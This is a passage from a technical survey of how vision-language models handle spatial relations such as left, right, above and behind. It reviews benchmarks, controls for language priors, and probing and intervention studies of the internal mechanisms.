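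Confusion over frames of reference can't explain most of the models' errors on left and right. A caption counts as true if it holds in either the viewer's frame or the landmark's own. In one photograph, a potted plant is to the left of a bench from the viewer's position but on the bench's own right-hand side, so "at the right side of the bench" is true, and all three trained models got it wrong. But only 11% of the 616 true captions about left and right were true only in the landmark's frame. If half the captions are true, a model that applied the viewer's frame perfectly and ignored the landmark's would score about 94%. ViLT, one of the two best models on VSR, scored 54% on left and right.

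### Two captions for one picture

Another way to control for guessing is to keep the picture and change the caption. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) does this in the relation part of its ARO benchmark. A model sees a photograph and chooses between two captions with the nouns swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". This part has 23,937 of the benchmark's more than 50,000 items, and random guessing gets 50% right.

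Averaged over all the relations, the best of the four existing models, X-VLM, scored 73%, while CLIP scored 59%. For "to the left of" and "to the right of", which make up almost two-thirds of the items, every model scored between 49% and 52%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues concluded that the models often treat a caption as a "bag of words", ignoring the order of the words. They also randomly shuffled the words in every caption for 5,000 photographs and tested whether models could still match the photographs to their captions. BLIP's first choice was a correct caption for 81% of the photographs when the words were in order and for 69% when they were shuffled. Contrastive training is much the same task, so it does little to make a model learn which object is in which role.

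NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained with swapped captions as wrong answers, was meant to fix this. It averaged about 80% on the relations and got 91% of the "inside" items right, but it still scored 50% on left and right.

Swapped captions have a weakness, which is that the wrong one is often absurd. Nobody needs a photograph to reject grass that eats horses. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, measured how much this matters by replacing each photograph with an unrelated one from the same benchmark. They included another swapped-caption test, about who does what to whom:

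| Model | Right photograph | Wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73% | 41% |
| NegCLIP | 85% | 63% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93% | 89% |

The score of LLaVA-1.5, a generative VLM from 2023, barely depended on the photographs. NegCLIP beat CLIP by 12 points with the right photographs but by 21 points with the wrong ones, so it had apparently learned a good deal about which sentences are plausible. This may partly explain its high score for "inside" on ARO, since "the cat is inside the box" is far more plausible than "the box is inside the cat".

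Li and colleagues subtract the second score from the first to get what they call the grounded gain. For LLaVA-1.5 it is under 5 points here, compared with 16 on ARO's left–right items, where the model scored 66% and 49%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model scores 89% here with the wrong photographs, which leaves only 11 points to gain. Solving the formula above for s gives about 0.41 on this test and 0.32 on ARO's left–right items, so the model may have used the picture at least as much here. Grounded gains are easier to compare when p is the same everywhere, so the researchers used only direction-balanced sets for their main comparison. In these sets, preferring one direction doesn't help, and models with the wrong photographs do no better than chance.

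### One mug, one table, four photographs

Kamath and colleagues built this kind of balance into their benchmark, What'sUp, by taking the photographs themselves. It contains 820 photographs in 205 sets of four. In half the sets, the four photographs show an object on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table or chair. In the other half, they show one object in front of, behind, to the left of and to the right of another on a black tabletop. The researchers used a tripod to keep the rest of the scene almost the same. Some of the arrangements are unusual. An image search for a mug under a table, for example, found no accurate results.

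Take the set with a mug and a table. For each of the four photographs, the model chooses between "a mug on a table", "a mug under a table", "a mug to the left of a table" and "a mug to the right of a table". Suppose it ignores the photograph and chooses these captions with probabilities a, b, c and d. The probabilities are the same for all four photographs because the words are the same. The model has a chance a of being right about the first photograph, b about the second, c about the third and d about the fourth, so the expected number of right answers is

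a + b + c + d = 1

A model that always answers "on" gets one of the four photographs right, or 25%, however strong the prior is. So 25% is the right baseline here, even though "on" would score far higher on ordinary photographs of mugs.

A model that can distinguish "on", "under" and "beside" but has to guess between left and right would average three out of four, or 75%. Kamath and colleagues therefore also count how often a model gets all four photographs in a set right. The model that guesses between left and right would manage this for a quarter of the sets, and a model that ignores the photographs for at most one in 256.

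People got all 100 photographs in a sample right. The best of the 18 models, a version of BLIP trained to answer questions about images, scored 47.8%. One version of CLIP scored 31.0%, and a larger version scored 26.1%. Some models gave the same one or two prepositions for every photograph.

The researchers found a likely cause in LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images used to train such models. Only about 0.2% of the captions contain prepositions such as "under" or "left of" in a spatial sense. Even in these, it may be unclear whose left is meant, or the relation may be obvious without the image, as in "a house above water". Captions in the same training batch also almost never differ only in a preposition, so contrastive training rarely requires the model to use one.

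More training of the same kind did not solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues trained CLIP on four million captions that contained prepositions, each alongside a copy with the opposite preposition. CLIP learned to narrow the choice down to those two captions, but not to choose between them. Changing the wording helped more. CLIP models correctly identified which of two objects was "behind" the other 52% of the time, but this rose to 67% when the captions said "in the background", a phrase that is much more common in LAION. The models therefore seem to have had some of the information without connecting it to the word "behind".

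### Single pictures and moving cameras in 2026

Newer generative models do far better on the same photographs. Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Space?*, published in January, ran What'sUp again:

| Model | What'sUp score |
|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (2023) | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.5% |
| People | 100% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that choosing the right preposition for a single image is now "largely a solved problem". A model can't score 99.5% on What'sUp from its prior or by guessing between left and right. It could in principle have memorised the benchmark, which has been public since 2023. But Deng and colleagues also labelled a new set of photographs of real rooms, where models had to choose between six relations for two objects. GPT-5 got 87% of these right and Qwen3-VL-32B got 76%, compared with 17% for guessing.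 Memorisation alone is unlikely to explain these scores. They are still well below 99%, and without a human score it is hard to say how many of the errors come from ambiguous scenes. The conclusion is fair for tidy photographs but probably a bit too strong for cluttered rooms.

The same models did much worse when they had to relate two pictures. In the main task, a model sees two photographs of the same object taken from different positions and chooses between two descriptions of how the camera moved and turned between shots. Performance is measured by macro-F1, an average over the two possible answers on which random guessing gets 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.66 on one collection of photographs and 0.64 on another. LoFTR, a specialised program that matches points between images, scored 0.99 and 0.92, and people scored 0.91 on a sample of 40 pairs. Most of the other VLMs scored close to 0.5 or below.

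Deng and colleagues then swapped the order of the photographs, which reverses the right answer. A model that doesn't use the photographs gives the same answer both times. GPT-5 reversed its answer in only 59.7% of cases, compared with 50% for random answers, and some models kept giving the same answer whatever the order. If both answers are correct equally often, a model that always gives the same one gets a macro-F1 of 0.33. LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.35, so it probably gave the same answer almost every time. The prior that no longer affects scores on mugs and tables can still determine a model's answers when the visual task is too hard.

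GPT-5 did better when the camera moved or turned in only one way, averaging 0.90, although it scored just 0.46 on roll, where the camera turns like a steering wheel. When told which way an object had shifted between the two pictures, most models still failed to infer that the camera had moved the opposite way. GPT-5 was almost perfect once the prompt stated this rule, but it could then work out the answer from the text. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, so these scores may understate what the best systems can do, but they show that a near-perfect What'sUp score implies little about geometry across views.

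### Taking the picture away

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured priors more directly in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*. They replaced the photograph with a grey rectangle of the same size and asked the same questions. These came from ViewSpatial-Bench and were about where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, with two possible answers. A blank image is an odd input that might confuse a model for other reasons, so they also tried several alternatives, including a real photograph that didn't match the question. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each of the two right answers, so always giving the same answer scores 50%.

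| Direction | Right photograph | Grey rectangle | Wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right | 83% | 51% | 51% |
| Above–below | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| Front–back | 32% | 46% | 46% |

The model's left–right answers clearly depended on the photograph, but its above–below answers were just as accurate without it. On the front–back questions, the model did worse than chance with the photograph and closer to chance without it.

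Liao and colleagues attribute the above–below result to the model answering "above" by default. Given only the question, the model was right about 99% of the time when the answer was "above" and only about 40% of the time when it was "below", a balanced accuracy of 70%. Always answering "above" would have given 50%, so the default can't be the whole explanation. The names of the objects must have helped too, as they would in a question about a lamp and a rug, because lamps are usually above rugs.

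This prior could easily have been mistaken for hidden visual knowledge. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, recovered the right answer to above–below questions 94% of the time. When the researchers amplified the relevant internal signal, the model's accuracy rose by 21 points with the real picture and by 19 points with a grey rectangle in its place, so most of the gain did not depend on the picture.

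On front–back questions, a probe recovered the right answer 77% of the time, although the model answered fewer than a third of them correctly. A mixture of reading the picture and guessing can't explain a score that low, because s in the formula would have to be negative. The model must have been extracting information about depth and then swapping front and back.

One possible reason is a difference in conventions, as when English and Hausa speakers disagree about which side of a tree is its front. Liao and colleagues suggest something similar, although asking which object was "closer" or "farther" instead didn't help (33%). The same model did much better on other tests, getting 99.5% right on "in front of" and "behind" in What'sUp, and 73% on a different benchmark that asks which object is closer to the camera. The failure was on just 153 front–back questions, all from one benchmark, so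 that benchmark's labels are worth checking before concluding that VLMs get depth backwards.

The 14 models tested, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. Left–right answers depended on the photograph in all of the more capable models, while three of the smallest models scored at chance. Above–below answers relied mainly on prior expectations. Most of the larger models scored below chance on front–back questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the newest, scored lowest (22%).

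### How a high score and a strong prior can coexist

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 99.5% on "on" and "under" in What'sUp, but 48% when it was given the wrong photographs. So it can read this relation from a picture almost perfectly, even though its answers on the closely related "above" and "below" were no better with a photograph than without one. In a tidy photograph of a mug and a table, s is close to 1, so the prior has almost no effect on the answer. The prior still determines the answer when the picture is blank or too cluttered for the model to interpret.

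A score can also be high because the model can guess the answer from the words. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 95% on the above–below questions, and Liao and colleagues report that in all the capable models these scores were about the same without the right photograph. If the words are enough to get 95%, the picture can add at most 5 points. A blank-image test then shows that the model didn't need the picture, but not that it couldn't have used it. To test whether it can, a tester has to include pictures that contradict the answer the words suggest, such as a mug under a table.

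### Which failures remain in which models

*Readout Blindness* (October 2026) compares two generative VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3.6, with two contrastive encoders, CLIP and SigLIP 2, on the same direction-balanced sets. The generative models produced written answers. The other two are contrastive, so the researchers used their matching scores.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3.6-27B |
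|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, left and right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 66% | 90% |
| VSR, left and right | 50% | 54% | 55% | 64% | 88% |
| What'sUp, tables and chairs | 25% | 27% | 29% | 44% | 99% |
| What'sUp, tabletop (two choices) | 50% | 54% | 52% | 65% | 100% |

The old claim that contrastive encoders fail at spatial relations still holds. SigLIP 2, though much newer than CLIP, does hardly any better, and neither do NegCLIP and two other encoders that researchers trained specifically to handle word order and roles. However, Li and colleagues recovered the right direction for 90% of ARO's left–right items from CLIP's patch vectors without training CLIP further, so the vectors contain the information even though the matching score doesn't reflect it.

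The claim that generative VLMs can't tell left from right was roughly true of LLaVA-1.5 in 2023 but is now out of date. Qwen3.6-27B scores high on the left–right sets and falls to about chance when given the wrong photographs, so its high scores do depend on the pictures. Swapped captions are a weaker test of whether these models treat a caption as a "bag of words", because their language training lets them reject absurd captions without using the picture. ARO's left–right items avoid this problem.

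Tests that score captions can make a generative model look worse than it is. On those items, Qwen3.6 scored 90% when it wrote an answer but 75% when the researchers compared the probability it assigned to each candidate.

A score of 88% on VSR's left–right items leaves room for improvement, though some of the errors may come from captions that define left and right from the landmark's point of view. Priors also still affect answers to above–below questions about cluttered scenes, at least in the open models that Liao and colleagues tested.

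*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the left–right errors that remain in open models with up to 8 billion parameters. In most of these errors, the model gives the same relation whichever object the question is about. For example, it puts the cup left of the plate and also the plate left of the cup. The smallest Qwen model tested sometimes defaults to "left". The other errors could come from failing to locate one of the objects or losing track of which is the target and which is the landmark.

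## How a relation is carried inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) that answers left–right questions almost perfectly might have learned a general way to compare positions, or it might have learned separately what mugs beside tables and dogs beside sofas look like. Its answers rarely show which. A general method should produce a pattern in the network's internal activity that is the same for any pair of objects, and altering that pattern should change the answer.

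### Probes and interventions

A probe tests whether the internal activity contains a piece of information, such as whether a cup is left or right of a lamp:

1. Run the network on many pictures and record the vector h at one point inside it.
2. Train a small classifier, typically ŷ = Wh + b, to predict the relation from h.
3. Test the classifier on new pictures, preferably with other objects.

If the probe succeeds, h contains the relation in a form that a simple calculation can extract, but the network may never perform that calculation. Suppose h consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the cup is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, but the next layer uses only the second. The probe could always be right by using the first number, even though that number has no effect on the network's answer. Something like this happened with Liao and colleagues' front–back questions, where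 a probe gave the right answer far more often than the model did.

An intervention tests whether the information makes a difference:

1. Run the network on a picture with the cup on the left and note the answer.
2. Run it on a picture with the cup on the right and record h.
3. Run it on the first picture again, but replace h with the value from the second, and let the rest of the network compute as usual.

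If the answer changes from "left" to "right", h affects the answer. Even this test needs a control, because any damage to the network will flip some answers when only two are possible. Researchers therefore also make random changes of the same size and compare the results.

### Left and right in a row of ten pixels

In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained small contrastive models on pictures made of a single row of ten pixels. Each object was a number that filled one pixel, and captions read like "3 is on the left of 8". In a typical run, training included 20 objects on their own but only 15 of them in pairs. The test used pairs of the other five. For a picture of 17 and 19, the model had to score the right caption higher than every other caption, including the one with the two objects swapped.

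The models learned to do this if the training pairs covered enough different objects. Showing each pair in more arrangements made little difference. To find out how the models did it, the researchers repeated the experiment on a simplified model with a single layer of attention, the operation that updates one vector with information from others.

In this model, a summary vector takes a weighted average of the pixels' vectors, and the weights depend on a score for each pixel. Every vector is the sum of a token code e, for what is there, and a position code p, for where it is. With W a learned table of numbers, the score that the summary vector i gives to pixel j has four parts:

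score = eᵢ·Weⱼ + eᵢ·Wpⱼ + pᵢ·Weⱼ + pᵢ·Wpⱼ

The second part combines the summary vector's token code with the pixel's position code. In models that had learned the relation, this part changed steadily from one end of the row to the other, so attention was stronger on one side.

Suppose, for illustration, that the tilt adds 0.3 to the score for each pixel to the right, and that the first part scores object 19 0.5 higher than object 17 wherever they are. If the objects are three pixels apart, the tilt adds 0.9 more to the right-hand object's score than to the other's, which is enough to outweigh the 0.5 difference. The right-hand object scores 1.4 higher if it is 19 and 0.4 higher if it is 17. Because weights grow exponentially with the score, it gets 4.1 times the other object's weight in the first case and 1.5 times in the second. The average therefore gives more weight to the object on the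 right in both cases, and the tilt does not depend on which object that is.

When Yamamoto and colleagues set this part of the score to zero in a trained model, its accuracy fell to about 50%. The model could still identify the two objects in the picture, but not which was on the left. Models that had failed to generalise didn't have this tilt. Removing position from the vectors that attention averages also cut accuracy to 50%, so the tilt isn't the whole mechanism. The researchers found the same kind of tilt with pictures of 4 by 4 pixels, where accuracy on new pairs reached 98%, and with pictures containing three objects.

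Contrastive training can therefore produce a general left–right mechanism. But these pictures have no clutter, and the phrase "is on the left of" counts as a single word, so the result is weak evidence of what a model will learn from captioned photographs.

### Can one vector hold both content and arrangement?

CLIP seems not to have learned such a mechanism. In an early test on computer-generated scenes, *ReCLIP* (2022) found that spatial relations had little effect on CLIP's scores, and newer contrastive encoders do hardly any better. Kang, Song and colleagues argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) that more training could never fix this. According to their theorem, a system that turns an image and a caption each into one vector of length 1, and scores the pair by the angle between the vectors, cannot correctly represent any two of the following at once: basic content, which attribute belongs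 to which object, spatial relations, and negation.

The argument starts from content. Let c and l be the vectors for a picture of a cup and a picture of a lamp. A picture of both, with vector v, should score high with c and l and low with the vector o of every other object, so the ideal v maximises

v · (c + l − Σ o)

The sum Σ o equals the sum over all objects minus c and l. If the objects' vectors are spread evenly in every direction, the sum over all of them is about zero, and the expression becomes v · 2(c + l). The best v therefore points in the direction c + l. Since c + l equals l + c, a picture with the cup on the left gets the same vector as one with the lamp on the left, and no caption can match one better than the other.

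The weak point in Kang and colleagues' argument is the step that places v where the difference between its scores with the right and wrong objects is largest. Their condition for content requires only that v score higher with the right objects, so a vector slightly to one side would still meet it. For example, suppose there are three axes at right angles, one for the cup, one for the lamp and one spare. The picture of "cup left of lamp" is at (0.70, 0.70, 0.14) and the picture of "lamp left of cup" is at (0.70, 0.70, −0.14). Each picture scores 0.70 with the cup and the lamp and zero with any object on another axis. If the captions are at the same two points, each picture scores 1.00 with its own caption and 0.96 with the other.

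That margin is small, and a real encoder would need offsets that work for every pair of objects at once. Still, the models trained on rows of pixels do something similar. This step alone therefore explains why training that rewards content tends to discard information about arrangement, but it doesn't rule out a contrastive encoder that can distinguish left from right.

Kang and colleagues propose comparing every word of the caption with every patch of the picture, rather than comparing single vectors. They train a small network on the resulting map.

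### Lost, or only not read out?

This kind of remedy works only if the patches still contain the relation. Three studies from autumn 2026 looked for where the relation is lost, and their conclusions seem at first to conflict.

Li and colleagues blame the scoring. They prove that certain scores that treat the two objects symmetrically give the same value to a caption and its swapped version, however good the encoder is. A score based on the distance between patches is one example, because the cup is as far from the lamp as the lamp is from the cup. Their replacement changes sign when the objects swap. It matches each noun to the patches most similar to it, finds the centre m of those patches, and subtracts:

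D = e · (m_target − m_landmark)

Here e is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of the relation. If the cup's centre is 0.3 of the way across the picture and the lamp's is 0.7, D is 0.4 for "cup left of lamp" and −0.4 for "lamp left of cup". The researchers used this calculation to recover left and right from CLIP's patches on ARO. The proofs don't apply to CLIP's ordinary score. Swapping the nouns changes that score, but the correct caption scores higher only about half the time.

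Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, examined the step in which an encoder pools its patches into one vector. They compared the vector z(I) for a picture with the vector z(FI) for its mirror image:

z⁻ = ½[z(I) − z(FI)]

Whatever the two vectors share cancels out, so z⁻ contains only what mirroring reverses. Probes trained on z⁻ distinguished left from right in What'sUp photographs with 77% to 99% accuracy across ten encoders, while the encoders' own scores were at chance.

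To test whether bad wording was the reason, the researchers searched a million captions for the pair that best separated left from right in each encoder. The best pair got only 49% to 56% of new photographs right for nine of the ten encoders, and 68% for the tenth. The image vectors for these photographs contain the relation, but the caption vectors almost never point in the direction that would reveal it.

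A second experiment gave a different result. The researchers pasted two cut-out objects on a plain background and rotated their arrangement in steps of 90 degrees, keeping each object upright. The pooled vector showed almost perfectly whether the pair was horizontal or vertical, but for nine of the ten encoders, even flexible classifiers did little better than chance at telling which object was at which end. The correct one of the four arrangements could still be identified from the patches 81% to 99% of the time, so the information was lost in pooling.

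Mostajabdaveh and Zhou leave open why pooling has this effect. One possible reason the experiments' results differ is that only the mug moves in What'sUp, so a classifier can get the answer from a vector that records only which side of the table is occupied. In the pasted pictures, both places are always occupied, so the classifier needs a vector that records which object is in each place.

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, changed one spatial word in a caption, for example from "on" to "beneath", and checked whether a probe trained on unchanged captions identified the new word. They scored the probe by its share of correct identifications minus the share expected by chance. The vectors at the word's own position in CLIP's text encoder scored 0.93 out of a possible 0.94, but the vector for the whole caption scored only 0.07. A simple count of the caption's words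 scored 0.37. For colour words, the whole-caption vector scored 0.31, almost as high as the word count's 0.33.

Some of that loss comes from the length of the captions, typically five sentences. With only the edited sentence, the vector kept about half as much information about the spatial word as the word count did. It also kept only a weak trace of which noun came first. A probe could tell "cat on mat" from "mat on cat" 57% of the time.

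The studies reach different conclusions mainly because they examined different vectors. Li and colleagues examined the vectors for separate patches and words, which keep the relation, while Garg and Shani examined the single vector for a caption, which loses most of it. Whether the single vector for an image keeps the relation depends on the pictures. A contrastive encoder compares only the single vectors for the image and the caption, so losses in either one affect the comparison.

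Reading the patches directly can recover much of the lost spatial information. For each of 118,287 images, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou stored a position-weighted average of the patches alongside the usual vector. When they compared images of the same two kinds of object in opposite arrangements, accuracy on left and right rose from 51–53% to 81–96%. But this assumed that the query had already been split into target, relation and landmark. When a program did the splitting, average accuracy fell from 87% to 63%.

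Training was less successful. The researchers trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on natural images, including some models whose training captions all contained a true spatial relation, but average accuracy on left and right stayed at 50%. Putting the swapped version of each example in the same batch didn't help. They say that this doesn't contradict the results from rows of pixels, because the models, data and tests differ. Perhaps the toy captions force a model to learn the relation, since they contain only two objects and a relation, while a model trained on natural captions can keep improving without separating "left" from "right".

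### The third square, whatever its colour

Generative VLMs often use a vision encoder like CLIP's but extract more visual information from it than CLIP does. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2025) attributes this to several design choices, including keeping the patches separate, giving them position codes, and letting the question influence how much weight each patch gets.

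In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied what five open models do with those patches. Their simplest pictures show three coloured squares in a row, and the model has to name the colour of the square on a given side of another.

Suppose the first picture has red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the answer to its question is red, the leftmost. A second picture has squares in different colours, and the answer to its question is black, the rightmost. The researchers took the vector at the last word of the second question and inserted it into the model's run on the first picture, one layer at a time. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer stayed red up to layer 19. At layers 20 to 22, it was blue, the colour of the rightmost square in the first picture. From layer 23 onwards, it was black. At layers 20 to 22,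 the vector must have stood for something like "the third square", whatever its colour.

The next experiment tested where the order comes from. The researchers replaced the vectors of the red square on the left with those of a red square on the right of another picture, and did the reverse for the blue square. The colours stayed the same, so only information about order could change the answer. Replacing just the patches that showed the squares usually left the answer unchanged, but replacing the whole strip of picture around each square, including the empty background, switched it. The vision encoder had evidently spread information about order across the background.

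This is one of two mechanisms. To remove the encoder's signal, the researchers replaced each square's vectors with those of the same square alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's with those of an empty picture. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above the one in three expected from guessing. With the signal removed, replacing only the squares' patches did switch the answer, in the middle layers of the language model. The language model can therefore work out an order itself, presumably from the sequence in which the patches arrive, but this mechanism normally plays a secondary role.

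If the encoder's signal matters for photographs too, strengthening it should correct mistakes. The researchers added the directions that their probes had learned to every patch, without telling the model where the objects were:

| Model | No change | Random directions added | Order directions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60% | 65% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 57% | 72% |

They chose the strength separately for each question, which inflates the results for both kinds of direction, but the improvement persisted when they chose the strength in advance using other questions. Directions learned from horizontal rows also corrected above–below errors nearly as well as those learned from vertical rows. Cui, Prakash and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared code for order.

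### Mirroring the position code

The strips in the background suggest that the order comes from the vision encoder's position code. Cui, Yang and colleagues tested this by changing only the code and leaving every pixel in place. In a grid with W columns numbered from 0, they gave each patch in column w the code for column W − 1 − w. With ten columns, a cup in column 2 and a lamp in column 7 swap codes. If the model gets "left" from the position code, it should now answer as though the picture were flipped left to right.

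| Model | Agreement with the flipped picture's answer, normal code | Agreement, mirrored code | Answers changed by mirroring the language model's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9% | 93% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6% | 90% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 20% | 84% | 2.5% |

The last column shows the effect of mirroring a second set of position codes, which the language model attaches to the patches when it receives them. The column covers only questions that the model answered correctly for both the original picture and its mirror image. Mirroring these codes changed almost nothing. The test is weak for Qwen2.5-VL, because its second set of codes barely varies across the picture, but in InternVL3 mirroring changed the codes substantially and still had little effect.

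The main result is partly expected from the architecture, since a vision encoder treats patches almost identically apart from their position codes. The order in the position codes matters, but scrambling them also changes many answers by itself. Random rearrangements of the columns flipped 60% to 74% of answers when they reversed the order of the two objects, and 19% to 50% when they kept it.

Tests with more than two possible answers make this clearer. On What'sUp, mirroring the code changed nearly every left–right answer, and 72% to 95% of the answers switched to the opposite side. In the two Qwen2.5-VL models, most of the others became "on" or "under", even though mirroring a picture from left to right doesn't change whether one object is on or under another.

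The vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 32 layers. Mirroring the code in the last layer alone flipped 73% of answers, while mirroring it in the 28 layers where patches exchange information only within small windows flipped 7%. The code seems to affect answers mostly in the layers where the encoder can relate patches across the whole picture.

The test also supports the idea of a backup. When the vision encoder had no horizontal position code, the models' left–right accuracy fell to about 50%. Few answers were still right for both a picture and its mirror image. When the researchers mirrored the order and position codes of the patches in the language model, which they did for two models, about 30% of these answers changed.

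"Above" and "below" depend less on the code. Mirroring it vertically changed only about half to 70% of the answers in one benchmark, and random guessing between the two possible answers would give half. This is perhaps because some vertical relations are visible in the patches themselves. A patch that shows the bottom of a mug meeting a tabletop suggests "on" wherever the code places it.

### Who is left of whom

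The answer to "Is the cup left or right of the lamp?" depends on where the two objects are and which one is the reference point. Swapping their roles in the question reverses the answer, even though the objects haven't moved. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, used pairs of questions to test whether models keep track of these roles. Some pairs swap the objects in the picture, and others swap them in the question.

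Five of the ten VLMs tested answered every question about simple drawings correctly, including both questions in each pair. On What'sUp, a version of LLaVA-1.6 got 89% of the single questions right. It got both questions right in 81% of the pairs that swapped roles and 78% of those that swapped positions. If the two answers were independent, it would get both right in about 79% of pairs, so getting one right made it hardly more likely to get the other right.

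The researchers then traced how the answer forms in LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B by transferring vectors between the two versions of a scene. In the early layers, only the vectors for the picture affected the answer. In the middle layers, the effect came instead from the vectors for the words "cup" and "lamp" in the question, and in the late layers from the vector for the last word before the answer.

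To find what the middle layers add to those words, Song and colleagues took the vector for each object's name and subtracted that object's average vector. They then averaged the remainders over all the objects on the left to get a location code for "left" that contains nothing specific to cups or lamps. They computed a code for "right" in the same way. When they swapped the location codes of "cup" and "lamp", up to 75%, 94% and 88% of the answers in the three models changed to the opposite side. Random changes of the same size had much less effect. The method also worked, though less reliably, when a written description replaced the picture.

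They looked for the roles similarly, by comparing the vectors for the same object as target and as landmark. The difference was much the same for every object, whether the question mentioned the target or the landmark first. Weakening this difference made the models favour the right answer less. Strengthening it raised the share of What'sUp pairs that the models answered correctly both before and after the roles were swapped, from 71% to 74% in LLaVA-1.6 with pictures and from 58% to 66% in Pixtral with written descriptions. These gains are modest, but the researchers had computed the difference from simple drawings, so at least part of it carries over to scenes with other objects.

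The models therefore seem to compare the target's location with the landmark's, much like the subtraction that Richter and colleagues built into their network by hand, although nobody built this comparison into these models.

### Relations that need more than two locations

This evidence for a reusable mechanism comes from open models with at most 12 billion parameters, and it is strongest for left and right. It is less clear whether the mechanism also handles depth. Cui, Prakash and colleagues found that strengthening the order signal also corrected 53% to 68% of errors on relations such as "on", "under", "in front of" and "behind". But in a photograph of a tabletop, the object behind usually appears higher up, so a model could tell "in front of" from "behind" using only the order of the objects in the picture.

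Cui, Yang and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses an object's height in the image as a clue to its depth. Mirroring the model's vertical position code changed 51% of the depth answers that followed "higher means farther" and 17% of those that went against it. Randomly rearranging the rows had a similar but weaker effect, and the pattern didn't appear on another benchmark. The results are evidence that the model uses this clue, but not that it has a separate code for depth.

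A model could in principle work out "between" by comparing an object's location with that of each landmark, though none of these studies tested this. "Inside" requires more than comparing locations. A picture of a ball inside a glass bowl and a picture of a ball in front of the same bowl can show both objects in exactly the same locations, so a model that tells the pictures apart must also use information about boundaries, depth or which object hides which.

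It is unknown whether the largest closed models work the same way, because these experiments require access to a model's internal vectors. Outsiders can still flip the picture or swap the objects in the question and check whether the answer reverses. This tests whether the model is consistent but can't show what mechanism it uses.

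## Whether the skill carries over to other viewpoints, whole rooms and action

On the lower rungs of the ladder, a model can do well by comparing where two objects are in the picture. On the fourth rung, those may be the wrong positions to compare, because to say what is "left" for someone across the room, a model has to work out where things would be from there. GPT-5 scored almost perfectly on What'sUp but not on judging how a camera had moved, so success on single pictures is weak evidence of this skill.

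### Left of the car, from whose side?

*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether VLMs can switch between frames of reference. In the main part of its benchmark, COMFORT, a basketball moves in a circle around a landmark with a clear front, such as a car, a horse or a sofa. Each scene has 36 pictures, one for every 10 degrees of the circle. The car faces left or right in the picture, and the scene also includes a person facing right. The model answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is the basketball to the left of the car?" Some questions leave the viewpoint open, and others specify the camera's, the person's or the car's. The correct answer is "yes" if the basketball is anywhere in the half-circle centred on the direction in question.

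When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, six of the nine models favoured the camera's view, and the other three showed no clear preference. The camera's view is a sensible default, since English speakers usually favour their own view too. But the models couldn't switch to another viewpoint when asked. InternLM-XComposer2 got 86% right from the camera's viewpoint and GPT-4o got 78%, while every model scored close to 50% from the car's or the person's viewpoint.

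A model that ignores the instruction and always uses the camera's view would score 50%, the same as one that guesses. Suppose the car faces right, so its own left is the side further from the camera. A ball beyond the car and on the left of the picture is then "left of the car" in both frames, and a ball in front of the car (nearer the camera) and on the right is "left" in neither. The frames disagree when the ball is beyond the car on the right or nearer the camera on the left, so the camera's view gives the right answer for half of the positions. Because the models default to the camera's view, this seems a likelier explanation than guessing.

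Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in 109 languages. Suppose a red ball is nearer to you than a blue ball and to your left. An English speaker would say the red ball is in front of the blue ball and to the left. By the usual Hausa convention it is behind and to the left, and by the Tamil one it is in front and to the right. GPT-4o's answers fitted the English convention best in all three languages. Lee and colleagues machine-translated the questions, which may have made the other languages harder but would not explain why the errors matched the English convention.

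Recent models favour the camera's view less consistently. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models pairs of photographs of the same room, with one of the two relevant objects in each. The models chose between eight directions, so guessing would score 12.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 53% when the directions followed the first camera and 51% when they followed an object's own front. Seven of the 18 models did better in the object's frame, including Qwen3.8-Max (60% against 50%), while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 42% in the camera's frame to 24% in the object's. The object-frame set has only 63 questions, so small differences mean little. The best models can use a frame other than the camera's, but they get about half of these questions wrong in either frame.

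Smaller open models also have room to improve. *GeoAnchor* (2026) describes ViewSpatial-Bench as a set of more than 5,700 multiple-choice questions, some from the camera's perspective and some from that of a person in the scene. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 49% on this benchmark, and 54% after Wu and colleagues trained the model on up to 50,000 spatial examples.

### Close to people on average

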